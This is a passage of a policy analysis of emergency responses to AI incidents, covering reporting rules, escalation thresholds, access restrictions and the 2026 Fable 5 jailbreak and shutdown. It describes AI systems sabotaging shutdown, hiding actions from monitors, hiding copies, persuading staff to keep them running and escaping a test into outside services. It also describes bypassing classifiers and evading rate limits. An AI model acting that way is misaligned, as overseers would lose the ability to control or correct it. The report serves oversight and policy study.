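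Companies also need to know what counts as an incident. Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a *national security case* before releasing a model, arguing with evidence that the model poses no unacceptable threat. After release, it would have to report any event that weakens one of the claims. For example, if it had claimed that the model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid, it would have to report finding someone getting such help, even if the power supply was not disrupted. A developer could avoid having to report incidents by claiming very little, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal does not settle who would report on an open-weight model such as the one in Singapore, though the company hosting it is one candidate.

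### Checking what happened

In the Dublin case, the operator can see that a customer's agent is generating code to try passwords, and the hospital can see thousands of failed logins, so each has half of the evidence. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this problem *detection asymmetry*, in which developers see most early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them, while those who could assess the harm cannot see what triggered it. Verification here means checking whether the times, addresses and commands in the two sets of records match.

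The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that governors should invoke emergency powers only on objective, verifiable findings, and that a laboratory's internal warning should not suffice without independent scrutiny. That rule is sensible for an international body too, but it is hard to follow when the laboratory holds nearly all the data. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) observed in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation. They added that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

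California's November proposal would reduce this dependence. Licensed independent organisations would have continuing access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An evaluator who already had access could probably confirm or dismiss an alarm much faster than one who first had to negotiate access. Ortega would also give the agency access to the model, but only for an investigation after the immediate threat has passed, which is too late to help decide whether to issue an order.

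Some incidents leave no clear trace in any developer's records. Gomez and colleagues examined a group of Russian influence operations that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had uncovered. They concluded that the pattern would have stayed hidden even if every AI company had pooled its data. An oversight body would therefore need to receive reports from victims and national agencies as well as from operators.

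### Thresholds proposed since 2025

Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Company safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalating risks. Governments and researchers have since written several thresholds, but none binds states internationally. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

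The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, has more specific triggers. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Homeland Security secretary could issue an emergency order if an AI system's unintended conduct had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The secretary could also issue an order without such harm if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring systems, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. The measures would range from limiting access to a full shutdown, in proportion to the danger. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also mentions the risk that a measure could itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

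The bill would cover only systems that require over $100 million of computation to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. It also mostly excludes behaviour during controlled testing. Anadolu Agency points out that the breach of Hugging Face, which gave the bill its momentum, might therefore not have triggered it. This seems a serious flaw, because the breach extended beyond the test.

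California's proposal relies on judgement instead of numerical thresholds. State officials could order a halt only if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and the developer could not or would not act. This standard could cover dangers nobody has listed, but two honest officials might apply it differently.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order, to make the judgement more systematic. An official first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the law excludes it, as it might for military use. Three events call for escalation even before anyone suffers harm: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. For other incidents, the official checks whether earlier ones share the same root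 cause, so that she can assess them together. She then grades the type and severity of the harm on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria concern spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses that expose a flaw in other systems. The official then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert to share information or offer help, or discards the incident.

The Dublin case would probably begin as an alert, because the wave of password attempts crosses borders but has not yet done severe harm. If hijacked agents then disabled ten hospitals through the same flaw, the official would count the attacks as one incident and could escalate it.

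When the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. The five included an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries. An incident in which an autonomous coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work warranted only an alert, although nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

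The test is small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them. One result looks unreliable. They escalated a wave of sexualised deepfakes because the images, taken together, passed the severity threshold of Level 4, but they report that no single category of harm reached that level on their quantified scale. Another assessor could have left the incident at Level 3 and decided differently.

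The case for acting before harm occurs is more convincing. The EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require actual harm before an event counts as a reportable incident. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, an order would come too late to prevent that harm. The WHO's rules handle the equivalent problem for disease by requiring states to report even a single case of smallpox.

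### Severity classes and two kinds of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches response measures to the severity of an incident. Its framework covers catastrophic incidents in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. It sorts these incidents first by how extensive the response must be, then by whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

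| Class | Reach of the response | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments, steps that need human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on computing, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, a coordinated international response |
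| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, though automatic triggers generally suit this class poorly | Shutdown of power and production as a last resort |

An accidental loss of control might begin with trading agents that react to each other's orders faster than any person can follow. Breaking the connection ends the loop, so a circuit breaker that can be reset quickly suits this kind of incident well. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading after steep falls, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a safety reading leaves its permitted range. Gruetzemacher wants the breaker to leave the system disconnected if the breaker itself fails.

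An adversarial system works against the measures, perhaps by hiding copies or persuading staff to let it continue. Under the framework, an authority responds by escalating deliberately, starting with isolation and moving to harsher measures if necessary, with more senior officials approving each step. It keeps each measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are politically easy to adopt because familiar industries already use them, but preparations for escalation need authorisation at the level of national security.

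An intruder controls the agent in Dublin, so it fits neither column neatly. The official would do better to follow the adversarial column, because the intruder can adapt to countermeasures. Gruetzemacher also expects few incidents to affect just two or three data centres. An incident that has spread beyond one site probably involves many copies or many cooperating agents, and the response may have to go straight from one building to whole regions.

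### When nobody knows which kind it is

The official may have to choose between a breaker and escalation before anyone knows whether the system is adversarial. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because responders can rarely determine it during the first assessment. They note that international health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Gruetzemacher acknowledges some overlap between accidental and adversarial incidents, and describes accidents in which deeply embedded AI systems appear to act adversarially. Detection and verification are outside the framework's scope, so it gives the official no test for telling the two kinds of incident apart.

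In a Class 0 incident, the person deciding can largely manage without knowing whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Both responses begin by isolating the system and differ mainly in when it may reconnect. Mistaking an accident for an attack keeps the system offline longer than necessary. Mistaking an attack for an accident is usually worse, because the breaker resets and reconnects an adversary that has now learned what triggers it. A reasonable default is to let the breaker disconnect the system automatically but require a person to approve the reset until investigators know what happened.

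That default becomes harder to defend at Class 1, where keeping a cloud region offline for days on suspicion alone could do more damage than the incident. An attacker who knows the threshold for an automatic trigger can also keep an agent just below it, or exceed it on purpose to make a hospital lose the use of its own systems.

### How much a single alarm is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitoring program reviews a million agent sessions, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are real attacks. It catches 99 of the attacks, or 99 per cent, but also raises false alarms for 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless sessions, or 9,999 of them. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, which is about 1 per cent. The program is good at detecting attacks, but most of its alarms are false because harmless sessions far outnumber attacks.

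A second, equally accurate detector then checks the flagged sessions using independent evidence, such as the hospital's login records. It confirms 98 of the 99 attacks and wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,999 harmless sessions. About half of the sessions that both detectors flag are attacks.

To decide what to do at each stage, the official can compare the cost of a measure with the harm it would probably prevent. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *H* the harm it would do, *f* the fraction of that harm the measure would avert and *C* the measure's cost, she should act when

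*p* × *f* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*f* × *H*).

Suppose the attack would do $5 billion of harm. Blocking the agent's outbound traffic and lowering its quota would cost $2 million and avert 30 per cent of the harm, or $1.5 billion, so it is worth the cost if the probability of the attack is above 0.13 per cent. Suspending the model for every customer would cost $150 million and avert 60 per cent, or $3 billion, so it is worth the cost if the probability is above 5 per cent.

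| Evidence | Probability of a real attack | Expected harm averted by the partial measure (cost $2 million) | Expected harm averted by suspension (cost $150 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.01% | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| One alarm | About 1% | About $15 million | About $29 million |
| Two independent alarms | About 50% | About $740 million | About $1.5 billion |

A single alarm from the first detector justifies the partial measure but not suspending the model. The detector raises 101 false alarms for every real attack it flags. Taking the partial measure all 102 times would cost $204 million and prevent $1.5 billion of harm, while suspending the model each time would cost $15.3 billion and prevent $3 billion.

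The 5 per cent threshold compares suspension with doing nothing. If the partial measure is already in place and the two together avert 60 per cent of the harm, suspension averts only a further $1.5 billion, and its break-even point rises to 10 per cent. The probability after two independent alarms is still well above that. If the second detector finds nothing, the probability falls back to one in 10,000 and the official can lift the partial measure. Evidence as weak as a single alarm can justify that measure because it is cheap and she can undo it.

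Legal triggers do not always allow this sequence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred before ordering even the mildest measure. A 1 per cent chance of an attack would not meet that standard, so any action would be up to the operator. A better law would allow a brief, reversible restriction on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for a suspension.

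Chinese regulators imposed a limited restriction in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators cited data security concerns and restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Many other users could still run it.

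### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation depends on the second alarm being independent of the first. If both detectors read the same faulty log, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms. Only 98 of the roughly 5,100 sessions with two alarms would then be real attacks. The probability of an attack would be about 2 per cent, too low to justify a suspension, although the official might believe it was 50 per cent. An oversight body should therefore check where each alarm came from before counting it as confirmation. Records from a victim and from an operator are more convincing together than two warnings from the same monitoring software.

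Nobody knows the true rate of attacks either. If attacks were ten times as common as in the example, perhaps because a criminal group had just started a campaign, a single alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance of signalling a real attack, which is enough on its own to pass the 5 per cent threshold.

The estimate of harm can matter just as much. If the attack would do $500 million of damage instead of $5 billion, suspension is worth its cost only when the probability of an attack is above 50 per cent. At $50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. Deaths, psychological distress and loss of dignity have no agreed monetary value. Gomez and colleagues concede that any common scale for such harms involves value judgements, and that thresholds give more weight to harms that are easy to count. Claims of unlimited harm can dominate the calculation, because if the end of humanity is at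 stake, the formula will justify almost any order on almost any evidence. A short list of events that always warrant escalation is safer for such cases, since officials can agree on it calmly beforehand and others can check whether one of the events has happened.

The decision also depends on whose losses the official counts. The operator would bear much of the $150 million loss from a suspension, while hospitals in other countries would suffer much of the harm without one. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore refuse a suspension that is clearly worthwhile overall, which is a good reason to let a public authority decide.

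Time is the hardest limit. In the example, a suspension after the second alarm is still justified if it can avert just 6 per cent of the total harm, so a few hours' delay may be tolerable in a slow attack. But Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could move too fast for people to decide on a response. For those, operators and authorities have to do the calculation in advance and build the result into a circuit breaker. Since the breaker will usually act on a single alarm, its measure has to do little enough harm to be justified even with about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Blocking one agent's outbound network traffic could meet that test, but shutting down a region's power could not. Gruetzemacher likewise considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except possibly, at extreme thresholds, for incidents that have already left people unable to carry out containment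 themselves.

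## Restricting access to models and their outputs

In the Dublin case, the Californian operator can restrict the payroll company's agent faster than anyone can rewire a network or enter a data centre, because it only has to change the rules at its gateway, not the model. Operators already change these rules to counter fraud and abuse. An emergency order would specify which restriction to apply and to whom.

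O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early and systematic list of restrictions on AI models in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They sorted the restrictions into five groups: limits on who uses a model, how often, with which capabilities and for what purpose, and shutdown. They borrowed the approach from teams that respond to computer intrusions. Customers come to depend on a model, so a company will hesitate if its only option is to switch the model off. Having smaller restrictions available lets it act earlier, as a precaution.

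### From one account to the whole model

The mildest measure is to **suspend an account**. The operator marks the customer's key as invalid, and the gateway refuses the next request that carries it. The agent stops at its next step, but passwords it has already stolen keep working until someone revokes them. The intruder can also open another account. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an operator may not know who is using an application built on its model. In that case, the operator sees only the payroll company's key and has to suspend the whole company's account to stop one intruder.

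A **rate limit** slows an account down. Suppose the gateway gives each account an allowance of 100 requests, which refills at 100 an hour. An agent that needs 600 requests to break into a server uses up the allowance at once and then waits five hours for the other 500. But an intruder who divides the work among ten accounts needs only 60 requests from each and never reaches the limit.

Operators can block one kind of request with a **classifier**, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This *safety margin* makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to get through. An operator can widen the margin within minutes, but will then refuse more innocent users. Teaching a classifier to recognise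 a new trick takes longer, because engineers have to gather examples, then train and test the classifier.

The operator can also **reroute** a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If the classifier wrongly flags a programmer's request, the programmer still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Rerouting is safe only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task either.

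**Switching off tools** stops an agent from carrying out commands, though it can still suggest them. The operator fully controls only the tools on its own servers. If the payroll company's software runs commands in Dublin, the operator can refuse requests that mention such tools. But the intruder can rewrite the software to pick commands out of ordinary text.

**Holding outputs for review** means that a person or a second AI system must approve an answer before the gateway releases it. Review capacity limits how many outputs can be held. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the first detector raised 10,098 alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, a full day's work for 105 people. A hold therefore suits a few high-risk customers or one type of output better than a whole service.

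If the danger comes from a new model, the operator can **return to an earlier one**. Many customers request a model by a general name, and the operator decides which version handles the request. It can switch versions in minutes if the old one is still loaded on enough chips. Some customers' software will then behave differently, and any flaw that both versions share will remain.

Restricting a model to **verified customers** is a much harsher measure, at least for those it excludes. The operator serves only organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked, and it must have a list of them before the emergency. This restriction would not have stopped the agent in Dublin, because a payroll company with a hijacked account would probably have passed the check.

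Finally, the operator can **withdraw the model**. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between taking it off the market, cutting the power to its chips, and destroying it, which is the only permanent option. They warn that withdrawal can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, so hardly anyone depended on either.

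| Measure | What it stops | Whom it hurts | How fast it works | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Further requests from one customer | The customer, including innocent staff | Seconds or minutes | Reactivate the key |
| Lower the rate limit | Heavy use from one account | Customers with large workloads | Minutes | Raise the limit |
| Block with a classifier | One kind of request or answer | People with similar but harmless requests | Minutes for a wider margin; days or weeks for a new classifier | Restore the old settings |
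| Reroute to a weaker model | The stronger model's help with flagged requests | The same people, less severely | Minutes if the weaker model is running | Send the requests back to the stronger model |
| Switch off tools | Actions through tools that the operator controls | Customers whose agents carry out tasks | Minutes | Switch the tools on and restart interrupted tasks |
| Hold outputs | Harmful answers that a reviewer recognises | Anyone who needs a quick answer | At once, but every answer then waits | Release the queue |
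| Return to an earlier model | Dangers specific to the new model | Customers whose software relies on it | Minutes to hours | Switch back after testing |
| Admit only verified customers | Use by everyone else | All those without approval | Minutes with a list; weeks without one | Reopen access |
| Withdraw the model | All use through the operator | Every customer | Minutes to hours | Switch it on again, unless the operator has destroyed it |

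The order of the rows is approximate, since holding every answer could do more damage than returning to last month's model. Operators can also combine the measures. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company limits requests for everyone except emergency services and energy companies it has already approved.

Later work has mostly refined this list. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) placed it within *defence in depth*, which combines several imperfect protections so that an attacker has to defeat them all. Rerouting individual requests is newer, since the 2023 list included filters and a fallback to less capable systems when a model is withdrawn, but did not combine the two for single requests. Researchers have also begun to match measures to the severity of the danger. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,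 Rasser (2026) proposes a repair and monitoring for a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, narrower access and fuller logs when a model gives attackers moderate help, and an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security. He wrote this in July 2026 because the US government had just issued an emergency order without trying the lesser measures first.

### The report that led to the shutdown

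On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers that blocked cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to verified, trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in software.

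Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, or *jailbreak* it. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this on Thursday (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At 1 pm on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to pull both models, according to a source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The source said the officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

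On Thursday, the government could have taken the milder course of passing the researchers' report to Anthropic in confidence, setting a deadline for a fix, and asking the company to look for anyone else using the method. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and at that point it had only three days of traffic to search. Anthropic could then have suspended the accounts it found.

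Suspending accounts would probably have been enough if nobody besides Amazon and the government had known the method. But Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Suspensions would have hindered such a group only until it opened new accounts. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks.

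By Friday afternoon, Anthropic had no time to train a new classifier, but it could still have sent every programming request to its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers would have temporarily lost Fable 5, the better model, while everyone else could have kept it. Widening the safety margin would have been less reliable, because the method had already got past the existing classifiers. Rerouting programming requests looks like the best option in the table as a stopgap for a few days.

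### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the US. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

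Americans could legally keep using both models, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Neither an internet address nor a payment card shows whether a user in Chicago is an American or a Canadian citizen. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* calls a geographic restriction technically more straightforward, because an internet address gives a user's approximate location.

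Business customers made the sorting even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the restriction could apply to automated agents, sales platforms and coding tools that pass a foreign employee's request to the model. The operator may see only the employer's access key. So Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions", as LBC reported. Its other models stayed available.

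The result was crude partly because of the legal tool used. An "is informed" letter notifies one company that it now needs an export licence, and it takes effect without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A rule about recipients makes sense for chips, which have identifiable buyers, but less sense for a chatbot, where the danger depends much more on the request.

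Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the measure and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). It was also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order cancelled.

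Even with this tool, Lutnick could have written a narrower order. A geographic limit would have kept the service running for users in the United States, but missed foreign nationals there, and anyone abroad could have disguised their location. A few days' notice would have let Anthropic verify some American organisations, but left the bypass open for those days. An exemption for existing Glasswing partners would have been better, because Anthropic had already vetted them and the reported bypass concerned Fable 5.

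Exempting Anthropic's foreign staff looks like the easiest change. Rozenshtein warned that barring them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick himself granted this exemption.

### The dispute over severity

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the next day. He said a trusted partner had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that anything that lets outsiders operate a cyberweapon can hardly be called minor. Other officials described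 the order as a last resort after hours of requests.

Anthropic disputed nearly every part of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, and the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It said that the government had given only verbal evidence, and that recalling models on this basis would stop new releases across the industry. According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

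Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had entered the safety margin but had not reached the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and has a stake in the results. It has some outside support: more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".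 The government has not published technical evidence to counter Anthropic's comparison, so the public record favours the milder reading. A secret finding, for instance about Chinese use, could change that.

Part of the disagreement arose because there was no agreed scale for scoring bypasses. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on the last, because Amazon's researchers found it within about two days of the release.

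Sacks was right that when someone first gets past a safeguard, nobody knows how much further the method might go, and such a scale does not remove that uncertainty. Like a single alarm, the uncertainty more easily justifies a restriction that lasts a few days and causes little disruption than cutting off a model that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers were among those using Fable 5. Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

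### The return, and what changed

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the department could name every organisation that would use it. Fable 5 was open to anybody, so its safety depended on the classifiers.

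Restricting access to verified customers does not keep out every attacker. In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a company shuts out even its approved customers because attackers might hijack their accounts. Something similar had already happened in April, when unauthorised outsiders used information from a data breach to reach an earlier Mythos model. Whoever chooses the approved customers can also favour some companies over others. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request on the day of the partial return, and that critics called the selection of trusted companies unfair and opaque.

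Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

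Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 notifies the user of the block and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions.

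According to Anthropic's own results, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for Amazon. Rerouting therefore denies attackers the full strength of the newer model but does not remove the capability described in the report. This leaves much of the danger in place, unless that capability was not the danger, in which case the argument for a worldwide shutdown was weak from the start.

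A classifier and rerouting ended the dispute, so they would probably have worked in June too, once Anthropic had time to build and test them. The department could have ordered both measures by a deadline and required Opus 4.8 for programming until then.

A better classifier would not help with one of the government's stated aims, which was to strengthen its own security. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official told Axios on the first day that the model had to stay locked until this was done, perhaps for a few weeks. But a two-week suspension of Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners were using to find flaws before attackers did, would not speed up that work either.

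### The Italian orders on ChatGPT and DeepSeek

An order to stop processing people's data can lead a company to restrict its service. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data breach earlier that month. The order did not mention withdrawing a model, but OpenAI complied by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, while users elsewhere were unaffected.

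The block was simple to impose because OpenAI could use internet addresses as a rough guide to who was in Italy. For the same reason, users could easily evade it with a *virtual private network* (VPN), which passes traffic through a server in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output among those in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Daily data on internet searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks.

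Their data do not show how many people regained access to ChatGPT, since some programmers may have returned to their old ways of working. But if ordinary users could adapt within days, a location block would barely delay a determined attacker. Such a block can protect the people of one country from a service, as the Garante wanted, but not from someone who uses that service to attack them.

In April 2023 the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. It was unavailable for longer than Fable 5 was off the market, but for more than half of that time OpenAI had a public list of what it had to do. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June, by contrast, gave its duration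 only as "until further notice".

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had by then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, so new users could not easily install it. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still opened for many users in Italy without a VPN.

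The difference lay mainly in what each company stood to lose. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, where the Garante could fine it. DeepSeek had no office in Italy and disputed the Garante's authority altogether. If an operator's home state did not support an international body's orders, app stores and cloud companies could only partly restrict the operator from outside.

### Published weights

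DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, and the Garante's order could not affect copies already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, calling restrictions on them largely unenforceable. An authority can still make an open model harder for new users to access by asking websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop offering the model.

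*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, finds that open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones sharply, but that closed models remain ahead in the most demanding work on exploiting vulnerabilities. Restricting a closed model therefore helps most when it is clearly ahead in the dangerous task. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the closed model had no clear lead in the task in Amazon's report, since Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, generally publishes its models' weights.

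Heavy use of these restrictions may also make them less effective in future. After the June shutdown, the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. Customers who follow that advice no longer have to fear a sudden order from Washington, but an oversight body also cannot cut them off if somebody hijacks their agent.

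### Models that only their developer uses

Some of the most capable models have no customers yet, so their developers have no outside accounts to suspend and no product to withdraw. This was true of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, which were running in the company's own test. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

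Rate limits and tool restrictions can also work inside a company if its engineers send internal requests through a gateway. But the company itself would have to apply them, and outsiders would have few ways to notice if it did not. By contrast, when a model is available commercially, thousands of customers can see within minutes whether it has stopped answering.

Export controls can restrict which employees inside a company may use a model, as they did for Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a rule does little to constrain an agent running unattended. An order would have to limit the tasks the agent may run and the machines it can contact.

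### Blocking attackers without blocking defenders

A classifier that reads only the text of a request cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker when both use the same words. A security engineer at a hospital group in Nairobi might ask a model to find the weakness in the hospital's login page in order to repair it, and an intruder might send an identical request in order to break in. Depending on how strict the classifier's setting is, the model will either refuse both people or help both.

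The June shutdown had this effect on a large scale. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering legitimate defensive work. Such a block may hinder attackers less than defenders, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model without checking whether an employer's policies or contracts allow it.

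Verified access handles the problem better than a classifier because it takes account of who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted security researchers fuller access. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is refused. The hospital in Nairobi would not have qualified for a list of American institutions. An oversight body that orders a block on cybersecurity requests could require the operator to give the victims of the attack access within hours, even if they had never applied for it.

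## Segmenting the networks around an AI system

Scripts that the Dublin agent has already launched keep running after the operator in California cuts it off. Closing the network links around the agent's machines stops those scripts from reaching anyone else, but many office networks cannot do this without cutting off the whole company. On a *flat* network, nearly every computer can contact every other, so an intruder who takes over one machine can try to take over the rest. Security engineers call this *lateral movement*, and segmentation is meant to slow it.

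### Zones and the crossings between them

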